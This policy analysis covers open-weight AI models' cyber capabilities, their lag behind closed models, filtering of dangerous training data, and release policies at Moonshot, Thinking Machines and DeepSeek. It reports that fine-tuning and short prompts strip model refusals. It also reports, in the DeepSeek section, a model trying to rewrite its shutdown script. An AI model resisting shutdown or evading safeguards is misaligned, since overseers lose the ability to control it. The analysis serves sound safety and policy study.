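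The results are also preliminary. The way K3 was hosted allowed only some of the usual tests, and its overall cyber rating is based on ExploitBench alone, whereas the other models' ratings are based on many more tasks.

### Measuring the lag in months

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates how many months open-weight models take to match the best closed models, a delay that test scores alone do not show. For each open-weight model, AISI looked for a closed model with similar results and counted the months between the two release dates.

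It did this for both short tasks and long attacks. The 70 short tasks, which AISI calls narrow tasks, test separate skills such as finding flaws, reverse-engineering programs and breaking cryptography. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, while eight require more than ten years in the field. Each model got five attempts per task. For long attacks, the table shows results on The Last Ones, which each model attempted ten times.

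| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | none; below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

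AISI's main estimate of the lag is 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new range applies to GLM-5.2, and V4-Pro's result on the long attack falls outside it. CAISI (2026) separately judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills to be level with those of Opus 4.6, which also implies a four-month lag. It judged the model's general ability to be level with that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which implies a six-month lag.

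The lag is longer for extended attacks, and AISI is not sure why. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It may have lacked the security skill for the next step, or it may have been unable to sustain a plan over so many actions. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has far fewer of them than narrow tasks. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, sees the longer lag as a sign that open-weight models handle unfamiliar work less well than their scores on popular tests suggest.

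Open-weight models are cheaper to run, which partly makes up for their lag. A full 100-million-token run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about seventy V4-Pro runs for the price of one Opus run, but the extra runs would help little if the model got stuck at the same place every time. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so actual costs may differ.

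The lag can also be expressed as a difference in ability. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber task a frontier model can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate:

frontier task length ÷ open-weight task length = 2^(lag in months ÷ 4.7)

The best closed model could handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as an open-weight model could if the lag is four months, and about 2.8 times as long if it is seven. Two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well ahead of the trend behind these estimates, so the same lag may now mean a bigger difference.

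Later measurements give similar lags. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had "broadly held". By Faisal's count in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026), K3's successor arrived about four and a half months after the closed model it matched. The research group Epoch AI puts the lag slightly higher. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber ability, scored where closed models had stood six to seven months earlier.

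AISI counts from a model's launch, which is not always when its weights come out. For K3 the weights followed only eleven days later.

### Did the tests draw out the model's full ability?

AISI says its lag study probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. Some security practitioners think the underestimate is larger for K3. They think K3 reasons at great length, and suspect it used up its 100 million tokens on The Last Ones while it still had approaches left to try. Moonshot did launch K3 with maximum reasoning effort as the default.

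They also complain that the limit counts text again when the model rereads it. AISI's costs suggest they are right, because $85 for 100 million tokens is 85 cents per million, which would be very cheap for new text from a leading model. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens for new input and 30 cents for input it has already processed.

A higher limit would probably help the closed models too. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview, its performance was still improving at 100 million tokens. But models that already average 28.5 steps out of 32 have little left to gain, so K3 would probably catch up somewhat on this test.

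K3 is sensitive to the software that runs it, which is another possible source of error. If the evaluators' set-up did not pass all of the model's earlier reasoning back to it, K3 would have performed below its best, especially over a long attack. The assessment does not describe the set-up in enough detail to show whether it passed all the reasoning back.

Other observers think K3's scores on popular benchmarks are misleading. The Decoder suggests that K3's weakness in cybersecurity and mathematics could be a sign that Moonshot distilled it from stronger models. Clark suspects that Moonshot tuned the model to well-known benchmarks. Either could explain why K3 looks close to the frontier on familiar tests but does worse on others. But distillation does not always produce a weaker model. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, says that it did until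 recently, and cites GLM-5.1's cybersecurity skills as a counterexample.

A tight token limit or awkward software could explain some of K3's shortfall on the simulated network, but they are less likely to explain the result of 0 against 20 on code execution. K3 seems to have lacked that skill in July, though further training might add it. By mid-August another Chinese company, Z.AI, had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise on cyber tasks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in Z.AI's own tests GLM-5.3 came third on ExploitBench, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone with K3's weights and enough computing power could try similar training.

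### Claude Mythos Preview and the time to prepare

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. While only closed models have a given ability, their developers can offer it to defenders first and filter what everyone else does with it. Once an open-weight model catches up, attackers can use the same ability without those filters.

Anthropic tried to use this time with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026. In the company's tests, the model found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. AISI found it was the first model to complete The Last Ones. Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to more than forty organisations whose software many people depend on, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, so that they could find and fix flaws in that software. It later extended the programme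 to around 200 organisations.

The announcement warned that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate" (quoted in Lambert, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, 2026). In June, the leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI models were only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats (Axios, *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026).

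Members of a private Discord group reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, despite the restriction. They had access to the service but not the weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out. Meta could not do that after the LLaMA leak. In June, Anthropic released the next version to the public as Fable 5, with filters, and to approved organisations as Mythos 5, the same model with some of the filters lifted.

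A developer that intends to publish its weights can do something similar, but only until it publishes them. Z.AI offered GLM-5.3 to selected security partners in controlled environments before releasing the weights.

### Is a window of months long enough?

Lambert, who writes about open models, considers GLM-5.3 the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos Preview. Its weights were out by about early September, roughly five months after Anthropic announced that model. Epoch's index suggests that GLM-5.3 was still slightly below that level, in which case defenders had a little longer.

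Within two weeks of the restricted release, Mozilla announced it had used Mythos Preview to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. The first fifty Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 flaws that Mythos rated as high or critical in severity, but by September only 10% of the flaws had been disclosed and less than 1% had been fixed, according to the security researcher Patrick Garrity. The software's maintainers rated fewer of them as severe than Mythos did, so part of the backlog may matter less than the total suggests.

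The slow part is mostly human work, because people have to confirm that a reported flaw is real, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and get users to install it. Mozilla, which has paid engineers and a browser that updates itself, fixed a great deal in five months. That was not nearly enough time for everyone else. A volunteer project may have neither advantage, and a hospital may run the same equipment for years because replacing its software is expensive or risky.

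Patching can also help attackers, because projects such as Firefox develop their software in public and a repair can appear in the published code before the update reaches users. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. The danger from these flaws depends on the time between publishing a repair and delivering it. Once an open-weight model can carry out such attacks, a long capability lag doesn't protect users, and repairing more flaws creates more opportunities for attack. Software makers can reduce the danger by shipping updates sooner after the repair becomes visible.

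Lambert doubts that the consequences are as bad as many people predicted. In early autumn he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had been open-weight from the start. By then GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and he saw little public evidence of change. A rush of critical vulnerability disclosures followed in October, nicknamed "Black October", and the Wall Street Journal reported that emergency response teams were under strain. At the end of the month Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and that "fine" might not be the right word.

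October's events are hard to interpret. A disclosure means that somebody found and reported a flaw, so a surge of them may show defenders catching up as much as attackers getting ahead. Lambert also points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack: to use the one Epoch found in Firefox, a criminal would still have to get people to visit a malicious website. A month or two without a disaster is some evidence against the worst predictions, but criminals need time to adopt new tools.

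Even if the lag stays the same, open-weight models will become more capable. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two closed OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, broke into a better-protected simulated network in every run they completed. Faisal reports that AISI expects abilities at today's closed frontier to reach open-weight models during 2027. By then, defenders will need to have done more than fix known flaws, because the Astra models found their own ways into a network with no planted route.

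## Deep Ignorance and Kimi K3.1 Pro: leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

Fine-tuning can remove an open-weight model's refusals, so a developer may instead try to prevent the model from learning dangerous information by removing it from the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this for biology on a small model, and the method resisted fine-tuning much better than refusals do. Moonshot AI tried it for hacking in Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, but the model remained very good at hacking.

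### How easily refusals come off

In August 2026 a team led by the University of Waterloo in Canada and FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, published tests of 21 of the most popular open-weight models. The team used a standard set of attacks and got past the safeguards of all 21. Even the best protections had weaknesses, according to University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. This doesn't make all 21 dangerous, because removing a model's refusals doesn't make it more capable, so the worry is about models that are already capable. University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) quotes Sirisha Rambhatla, a professor there, warning that people could use such models for harm "in ways a single person could never manage manually".

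Most people who want a model without refusals don't have to modify one themselves. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face has thousands of ready-made ones, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss. The counts don't show how many people use these models, or for what.

A model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict trillions of tokens of text. Refusal training comes later and uses far less text. It changes how the model responds to certain requests but leaves most of the knowledge in place, so a little more training can remove the refusals and expose that knowledge again.

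Researchers have designed safeguards to resist this. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed the earlier attempts and found that attackers could consistently undo them within several hundred training steps, often fewer. A step is one adjustment of the weights, made after the model has processed a small batch of text. In their experiments, one of the strongest of these safeguards soon stopped working even when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. A law firm that adapts a model to its own contracts could therefore weaken the safeguards by accident.

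### Removing the biology before training

O'Brien and colleagues, most of them at the research group EleutherAI or the UK AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of instructional and specialist material. One model trained on the unfiltered text. For the others, the team first removed documents closely related to biological weapons. The models were otherwise the same, so any difference in what they knew should come from the missing documents.

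The filter has two stages. In the first, a program searches every document for terms on a list of specialist vocabulary. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, go straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small language model trained on about 198,000 examples to tell dangerous material from ordinary biology judges the rest. The word search takes little computing power, and because it clears most of the text, the second stage used only 0.83% of the computing power needed to train the main model.

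The team also tried skipping the second stage and discarding everything the word search caught. This stronger filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training text and 9.4% of those in the final portion. The weaker filter used the second stage only on the final portion, where it removed about 5%. Both filters therefore removed roughly one document in twelve from the main text, and Casper and colleagues point out that many of those were harmless.

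Deep Ignorance measured the effect with a public set of multiple-choice biology questions that are harmless in themselves but close to what a weapon-maker would need to know. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this set, when guessing at random among four options should score 25%, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance. The team found no loss in common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

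The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on scientific text of the kind the filter had removed. After up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens, the models still scored low. That is more than ten times as much hostile training as the earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia also made no difference. Removing a model's refusals exposes only what it already knows, so someone who wants weapons biology from a filtered model has to teach it the subject.

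The experiment is good evidence that filtering stops a hobbyist, but it doesn't show what a well-funded group could do with more computing power and better data. Each of these attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 cards, or roughly $100 at the October 2026 price of the slightly older H100, while OpenAI's study of gpt-oss assumed an attacker with at least a million dollars. A single well-funded group could undo the protection for everyone if it taught a model the missing knowledge and then shared it. That seems less likely than someone sharing a model with its refusals removed, because teaching a model weapons biology takes expertise as well as money, and few people with both would want to publish what they had made.

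### What the filtered models could still do

A model trained without a fact can still use it when someone supplies it. Deep Ignorance tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, asking each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. An attacker could get the same effect by connecting a filtered model to a search engine.

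O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can search for a document can also read it, so the model adds little. This is only partly convincing, because a novice may find the right paper but not understand it, and a model that can explain it or combine it with five others is a real help.

A second safeguard, circuit breaking, partly closes the gap. It is extra training that scrambles the model's internal calculations when the text concerns a dangerous subject. Models with both protections mostly failed the questions even when the prompt contained the answer. But when the team combined further training with supplied text, every defence it had tested failed.

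The team also tried teaching the models false biology, thinking that a misinformed model would be harder to correct than an ignorant one. It had another model rewrite scientific papers to include errors, then mixed them into the training data. This worked poorly, and the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. The team suspects that text full of biological vocabulary, even when wrong, helped the models guess well on the test.

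Nobody knows how well these results carry over to a frontier model. The experimental models were about a four-hundredth of K3's size, and the team trained them only until the unfiltered one got half the questions right. Casper and colleagues think larger models may need more thorough filtering, because they learn more from each document. A larger model might also work out a missing fact from related facts that the filter left in.

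The evidence from gpt-oss is discouraging, because Casper and colleagues read the later tests as showing that OpenAI's filtering of its training data was ineffective. OpenAI's filtering method may explain this, but it is hard to tell because developers who mention filtering rarely publish how much data they removed or how they checked the result.

### Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking

Moonshot AI launched K3.1 Pro as a hosted service on 23 October 2026. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with far more post-training, the stage after pretraining in which a developer shapes a model for use. Much of this was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just below Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

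The model's skill at breaking into software rose along with its other abilities. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot had not set out to train a hacking model and attributed the rise to security material it found scattered through its general training data and security tasks among its reinforcement-learning exercises. Moonshot removed both for the open-weight release and kept the general coding tasks.

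Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Its in-house test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model gets the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code the model chooses. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's figures for two other open-weight models, 33.3% for K3 and 85.7% for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash.

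Removing the security data lowered the score only slightly. Without the filtering, post-training would have raised the score by 57 points over K3, and the filtering reduced that gain by less than ten points. The reduction may also be partly noise. The four scores match solving 7, 17, 18 and 19 tasks out of 21. If the test really has only 21 tasks, the whole measured effect of the filtering is two tasks, which could easily be luck.

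Repeated attempts would make up much of the difference anyway. If all tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, the released model would reach 90% with four or five attempts instead of three. In practice it would need more, because models tend to repeat their mistakes.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot aims to avoid publishing weights that push forward "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot did not say that it had made the model safe. It said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This is a rule about marginal risk, but it assumes that criminals can use closed models as freely as open-weight ones.

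### The release and the outside tests

When Moonshot launched the hosted model, it promised the weights by 4 November, and it had likewise announced a date at K3's launch. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were on Hugging Face, so Moonshot met its deadline or came very close. The weights came about twelve days after the hosted launch, compared with eleven for K3.

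The UK AI Security Institute published its K3.1 Pro results in December, about a month after the model's weights were released. Its K3 results had come out before that model's weights. The institute compared K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, on three new simulated networks that were better protected than the one it used for K3. Faisal gives the scores.

| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
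|---|---|---|
| Small company with standard protections; the model starts inside | completed 3 of 10 attempts; average step 20 of 23 | completed 2 of 10; average step 19 |
| Similar company, patched and with tighter accounts; the model starts outside | completed 1 of 10 | completed none; best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
| Well-secured network with no known way in | completed none of 12 | completed none of 12 |

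The attempts were too few to distinguish the two models. A successful run with K3.1 Pro cost about $42. The designers had planted a route in the first two networks, and none of the networks had defenders who might notice an intruder.

These results are consistent with Moonshot's claim to be behind the frontier, since Mythos 5 was already months old. But they mean anyone can now download a model about as capable as one Anthropic had restricted to approved organisations.

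The tests can't show whether the filtering worked. The institute did not test exploit-writing, the skill Moonshot measured, and Moonshot did not release the unfiltered version. The only evidence for the 9.5-point drop is therefore Moonshot's own report.

K3.1 Pro refused none of the institute's tasks. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that the model refused nearly all direct requests for help with an attack, but that the researchers could get past those refusals almost every time. The model may not have refused any of the institute's tasks because they looked like legitimate security testing, which often involves the same work.

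### Why hacking is harder to filter out than biology

Making a pathogen depends partly on facts in a limited number of specialist papers, such as how a particular virus behaved in a particular experiment. A model can't easily infer these results from general knowledge, so removing the papers from its training data removes much of the ability. Writing an exploit, by contrast, depends mostly on general skills that customers pay for: writing and debugging code, following what a large program does with its memory, and working on a problem for hours.

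Moonshot's figures suggest the same thing, since most of the gain over K3 remained after the security data was removed. Either general coding practice produced that gain, or the filter missed a lot of security material.

Hacking is also easier to train back into a model than biology. A computer can check whether an exploit works, so a developer can let a model practise thousands of times and reinforce what succeeds, much as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. In biology, somebody has to do the experiment in a laboratory.

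However, the two experiments differed in more than their subject. O'Brien and colleagues filtered all of their models' training data. Moonshot started from K3, which was already pretrained, and seems to have filtered only the data for later stages. Some of K3.1 Pro's remaining skill may come from security texts in K3's original data. Filtering those out as well might have produced a larger drop in skill, but Moonshot would have had to pretrain a new model to find out.

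Dangerous biology can also be hard to separate from legitimate biology. From the studies so far, Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for narrower scientific topics or general tendencies such as toxic language. A developer who wants a lasting effect may therefore have to remove a good deal of legitimate biology. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering would work for hacking, because attack and defence are so closely connected.

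### What defenders lose

Attacking a program and repairing it both start with finding a flaw, and a working exploit is often the best proof that a reported flaw is real. Moonshot argues that open-weight models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. Large companies could apply for restricted models such as Mythos 5, but a small software project or a regional hospital probably could not, and a hospital may be unwilling to send its code to an outside service at all. Such defenders lose the most when a developer weakens an open-weight model.

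Filtering hurts attackers less than defenders because, although both can switch models, attackers have more reason to seek out the most dangerous one available. According to Moonshot, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash was already slightly better at exploits than the filtered K3.1 Pro. If only one developer filters, the main effect may be to send attackers to other models. But every developer could use this argument to justify not filtering, and filtering would do more good if most developers did it.

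Biologists face a similar loss, since vaccine researchers need much of the same virology as a weapon-maker. Because filtered models can still use text supplied to them, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a closed model could keep sensitive papers in a separate database and let the model consult it only for vetted users. The developer of an open-weight model can't restrict access this way, because anyone who already has the papers can give them to the model.

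The case for filtering is therefore much stronger in biology than in hacking. Filtering adds less than 1% to the computation needed for training, and a novice can't undo it in an afternoon. People who defend against biological threats also depend less on open-weight models than people who defend software, because a laboratory that works on dangerous viruses already has the papers and people who understand them. A volunteer who maintains an old piece of software usually has no security expert to turn to, so a model that is good at finding flaws may be the only help available.

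## Inkling and DeepSeek's release tiers: comparison with models already public

Moonshot defended its release of Kimi K3.1 Pro partly by pointing to closed models that were already more capable. Thinking Machines, an American company, and DeepSeek have worked out this kind of comparison more fully. Thinking Machines used it in 2026 to justify publishing the weights of its Inkling models, and DeepSeek made it the starting point of a general release policy that December. Both judge a release by its marginal risk.

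### What Thinking Machines tested

Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small accept images and sound as well as text. Neither was among the most capable models of its time. According to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the main question was therefore whether publishing the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The company also considered whether a harmful ability might be easier to use in Inkling than in other models, for instance because Inkling might be easier to customise.

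Its own staff tested what the models knew about weapons and cyberattacks and whether they could use that knowledge in realistic settings. The staff also sent the models direct requests for harmful content, tried to misuse them as agents, and ran harmful prompts in 17 languages alongside harmless prompts that looked similar.

Four outside organisations then tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI tried to make it break Thinking Machines' rules for its behaviour. Handshake AI examined how it treated vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide or with eating disorders. FAR.AI looked for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, and for signs that the model could tell when it was being tested.

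Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the tests on weapons and cyberattacks. These versions gave no new uplift and performed about as well as other open-weight models. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

Thinking Machines describes fine-tuning Inkling only to remove its refusals, which is narrower than OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss. The result shows what someone could get from Inkling with a cheap modification, but it is weaker evidence of what an attacker with specialist data and a large budget could get. The company gives no scores and does not name the models it compared Inkling with, so outsiders cannot judge how close the results were.

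The conclusion is still plausible. By the time Thinking Machines explained its decision at the end of July, anyone could download GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which were both fairly good at cyberattacks.

### The case for judging a release by what it adds

A developer that withholds a model prevents little harm if criminals can download an equally good one the same day, but it still deprives everyone else of the model, including law firms that wanted to run it on confidential files and researchers who wanted to study its internals. Tse and colleagues accept this argument for models that only provide what people can already get cheaply and easily. Judging releases by marginal risk also keeps testing in proportion, since a start-up whose model is well behind the best can reasonably do less testing than OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

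However, a release that adds no risk because it duplicates another model may add little benefit for the same reason, since law firms and researchers can switch to an equally good model just as criminals can. Supporters of open weights can reply that having several similar models is still useful, because buyers can choose between suppliers and a flaw in one model does not affect everybody.

A new model is also rarely an exact duplicate of one already public. It may be cheaper to run, better in some language or easier to adapt. These differences are often the reason to publish it, but some also help criminals. A model that matched Kimi K3 at cyberattacks and ran on a single graphics card would have no new ability, but far more people could afford to use it. A developer that compared only test scores would miss this, so Thinking Machines was right to consider ease of use separately.

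It is also hard to find out what existing models can do. Tse and colleagues observe that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a new model with the alternatives. Even OpenAI applied malicious training only to its own model, gpt-oss.

### Widening access in steps

Thinking Machines accepts that its approach will have to change as its models near the frontier, when there may be no equally capable open-weight model to compare them with. It proposes to widen access in steps, somewhat as OpenAI did with GPT-2, taking each step only when the evidence supports it.

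A limited group would first use the model through an API, so that defenders could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Vetted defenders could also fine-tune the model to build better defences, and vetted safety researchers could study its internals. Before releasing the weights, the company would give the public monitored access, which would show it what kinds of misuse people attempt.

The main difference from GPT-2's release is hosted fine-tuning, in which customers train the model on their own data while the weights stay on the provider's machines. This is riskier than prompt-only access, because a customer could train the model to misbehave, but less risky than publishing the weights. Thinking Machines believes hosted fine-tuning captures most of the benefits of openness, though it has a commercial reason to think so because it runs such a service, Tinker. A hospital that cannot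 send patient records to another company would gain little from this kind of service.

Under this plan, a model might never reach the last step, or it might become safe to publish later, once defenders have caught up. But Thinking Machines has yet to decide what evidence would justify moving to the next step, what would make it stop, and how to measure whether defenders are ready. Without those answers, a staged release can easily become just a wait before publication, as it did with Kimi K3.

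### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. It restated the company's commitment to open weights and described for the first time when it would keep a model's weights private. By the next day the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, according to the Chinese news report *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (观察者网, 2026), which gives no reason for the removal. Copies had already spread and several news outlets had described the document in detail, but its removal makes it uncertain whether the policy is in force.

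The policy covers four areas of risk:

- **Cyberattacks**, especially on a large scale.
- **Chemical and biological weapons**, where a model might make it easier to design, obtain or use one.
- **Harmful manipulation**, meaning persuasion or deception that affects large numbers of people or important decision-makers.
- **Loss of control**, in which people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model.

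DeepSeek releases models through its own hosted service and as downloadable weights, and each route needs its own approval. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that a model safe enough to host does not automatically qualify for open-weight release. The hosted service's filters do not come with the weights, so DeepSeek tests every model it plans to publish with those filters switched off.

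The safety organisation Concordia AI evaluated a DeepSeek model in November at the company's request. In one test, ChinaTechNews reports, the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 12% of attempts with the filters on and in 40% with them off.

According to 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*, DeepSeek's evaluators answer three questions in order for each area: what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The second question matters most for loss of control, where the concern is what a model does without being asked. It is much less useful for misuse of open weights, since fine-tuning can change what a model tends to do.

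DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the leading closed models available through an API. It uses the result to place the model in one of three tiers. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, gives the fullest account of the tiers.

| Tier | Ability in the area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | below the strongest open-weight model | a routine safety assessment |
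| L2 | level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | a red-line analysis, safeguards, a test without filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | level with or above the leading closed models | a red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

A red line is an outcome that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable regardless of what other models can do. The safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk remaining after safeguards. For L2 models, DeepSeek prefers safeguards that keep working after release, which favours measures such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data.

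According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek sets the tier separately for each area and ignores the model's overall ranking. This is sensible because a model can be mediocre overall and still be the best available at one dangerous task.

The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) lists their departments: management, security, legal, policy, model development, product and operations. The committee can also invite outside experts. DeepSeek requires the staff who evaluate models to be independent of those who manage releases. The final decision is less independent, because the committee that makes it includes people from the product and model teams, who have reasons to want a release.

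If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, choose a different version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). When it releases a model, it promises to publish a summary of the test results and its reasons.

### An invented example

The following example uses an invented model, Heron, and invented scores out of 100 from tests without filters. Higher scores mean more dangerous ability. DeepSeek uses expert judgement, not numerical limits, so a real decision would be less clear-cut.

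| Area | Heron | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 62 | 55 | 80 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 48 | 52 | 70 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 71 | 66 | 70 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 30 | 35 | 50 | L1 |

DeepSeek has to apply the L3 conditions because Heron is slightly better at manipulation than the leading closed model. Heron's average is 53, barely above the strongest open-weight model's 52 and far below the closed model's 68, so it would look like only a small step forward for open weights in an overall ranking.

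Suppose the filters on the hosted service work well against manipulation. DeepSeek approves Heron for hosting and considers the weights separately. In its red-line analysis, it finds that without the filters, the risk of large-scale manipulation is too close to the red line, so it keeps the weights private.

DeepSeek then trains a second version that scores 64 on manipulation, below the strongest open-weight model. This version is L1 for manipulation but still L2 for cyberattacks. DeepSeek carries out the red-line analysis for cyberattacks, adds safeguards and asks the committee for approval. If the committee agrees, DeepSeek can publish the weights.

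Suppose DeepSeek keeps the original Heron private for six months, and during that time another company publishes an open-weight model that scores 64 for cyberattacks and 73 for manipulation. Heron is now L1 in all four areas, so DeepSeek can publish it after a routine assessment, even though its ability to manipulate people has not changed.

### How small steps add up

The change in Heron's tier is correct by the logic of marginal risk, because someone who wants a manipulative model can already download a better one. But every release that raises the baseline for comparison makes the next one easier to justify. Bengio and colleagues' example showed how percentage increases in risk compound, and risk also builds up when developers allow a fixed increase with each release.

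Suppose that 10% of novices who attempt some harmful task with the best open-weight model succeed, and that developers may publish any model that raises this figure by no more than 3 percentage points. The next release raises it to 13%, which becomes the new baseline, and the one after that raises it to 16%. After ten such releases the figure is 40%, even though every developer followed the rule.

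Imprecise tests make the problem worse. A test with a 3-point margin of error cannot reliably detect any of these steps, so each developer can honestly report that its model is about level with existing ones. Thinking Machines described Inkling's results as in line with those of other open-weight models, which is compatible with a small step up.

A fixed limit would stop the increase. If developers agreed that a 40% success rate was unacceptable and left a 10-point margin for error, they could publish the first six models, whose success rates reach 28%, but would have to withhold the seventh, at 31%.

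Accumulation matters less if defences improve between releases. A model that finds more software flaws may do no more harm than its predecessor if software makers have already fixed the easy ones. However, defenders would have to keep up with every release, and the slow repairs after Claude Mythos Preview suggest that many would not.

### Do DeepSeek's red lines solve the problem?

DeepSeek's red lines include a fixed limit of this kind. 观察者网 reports that the red lines follow the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so DeepSeek did not simply choose lines that suited its own models.

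The lines do much to keep risk from accumulating across releases. Only a model that beats the strongest open-weight model can raise the baseline for the next release, and any such model is at least L2 and must undergo a red-line analysis. As long as its staff judge each step correctly, DeepSeek cannot cross a red line through a series of small steps of its own. 程 adds that DeepSeek will record each release's cumulative and marginal contributions to risk.

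But other companies can cross the red line. In the example with novices, suppose a less careful developer publishes a model with a 45% success rate. A DeepSeek model at 43% is past the red line but below the strongest open-weight model, so it is L1. DeepSeek could still withhold the model, because it has said it will not proceed with a release if the remaining risk is unacceptable. However, L1 does not require a red-line analysis, and the usual argument would favour release, since withholding the model would prevent little harm.

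A very capable model can look ordinary once a slightly better one is public, and this may already have happened with Kimi K3.1 Pro. In Moonshot's own test of exploit-writing, K3.1 Pro came slightly behind the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, so judged by that test alone, it would be L1 for cyberattacks under DeepSeek's policy. Yet it roughly matched the restricted Claude Mythos 5 in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. A broader set of tests might put K3.1 Pro in a higher tier.

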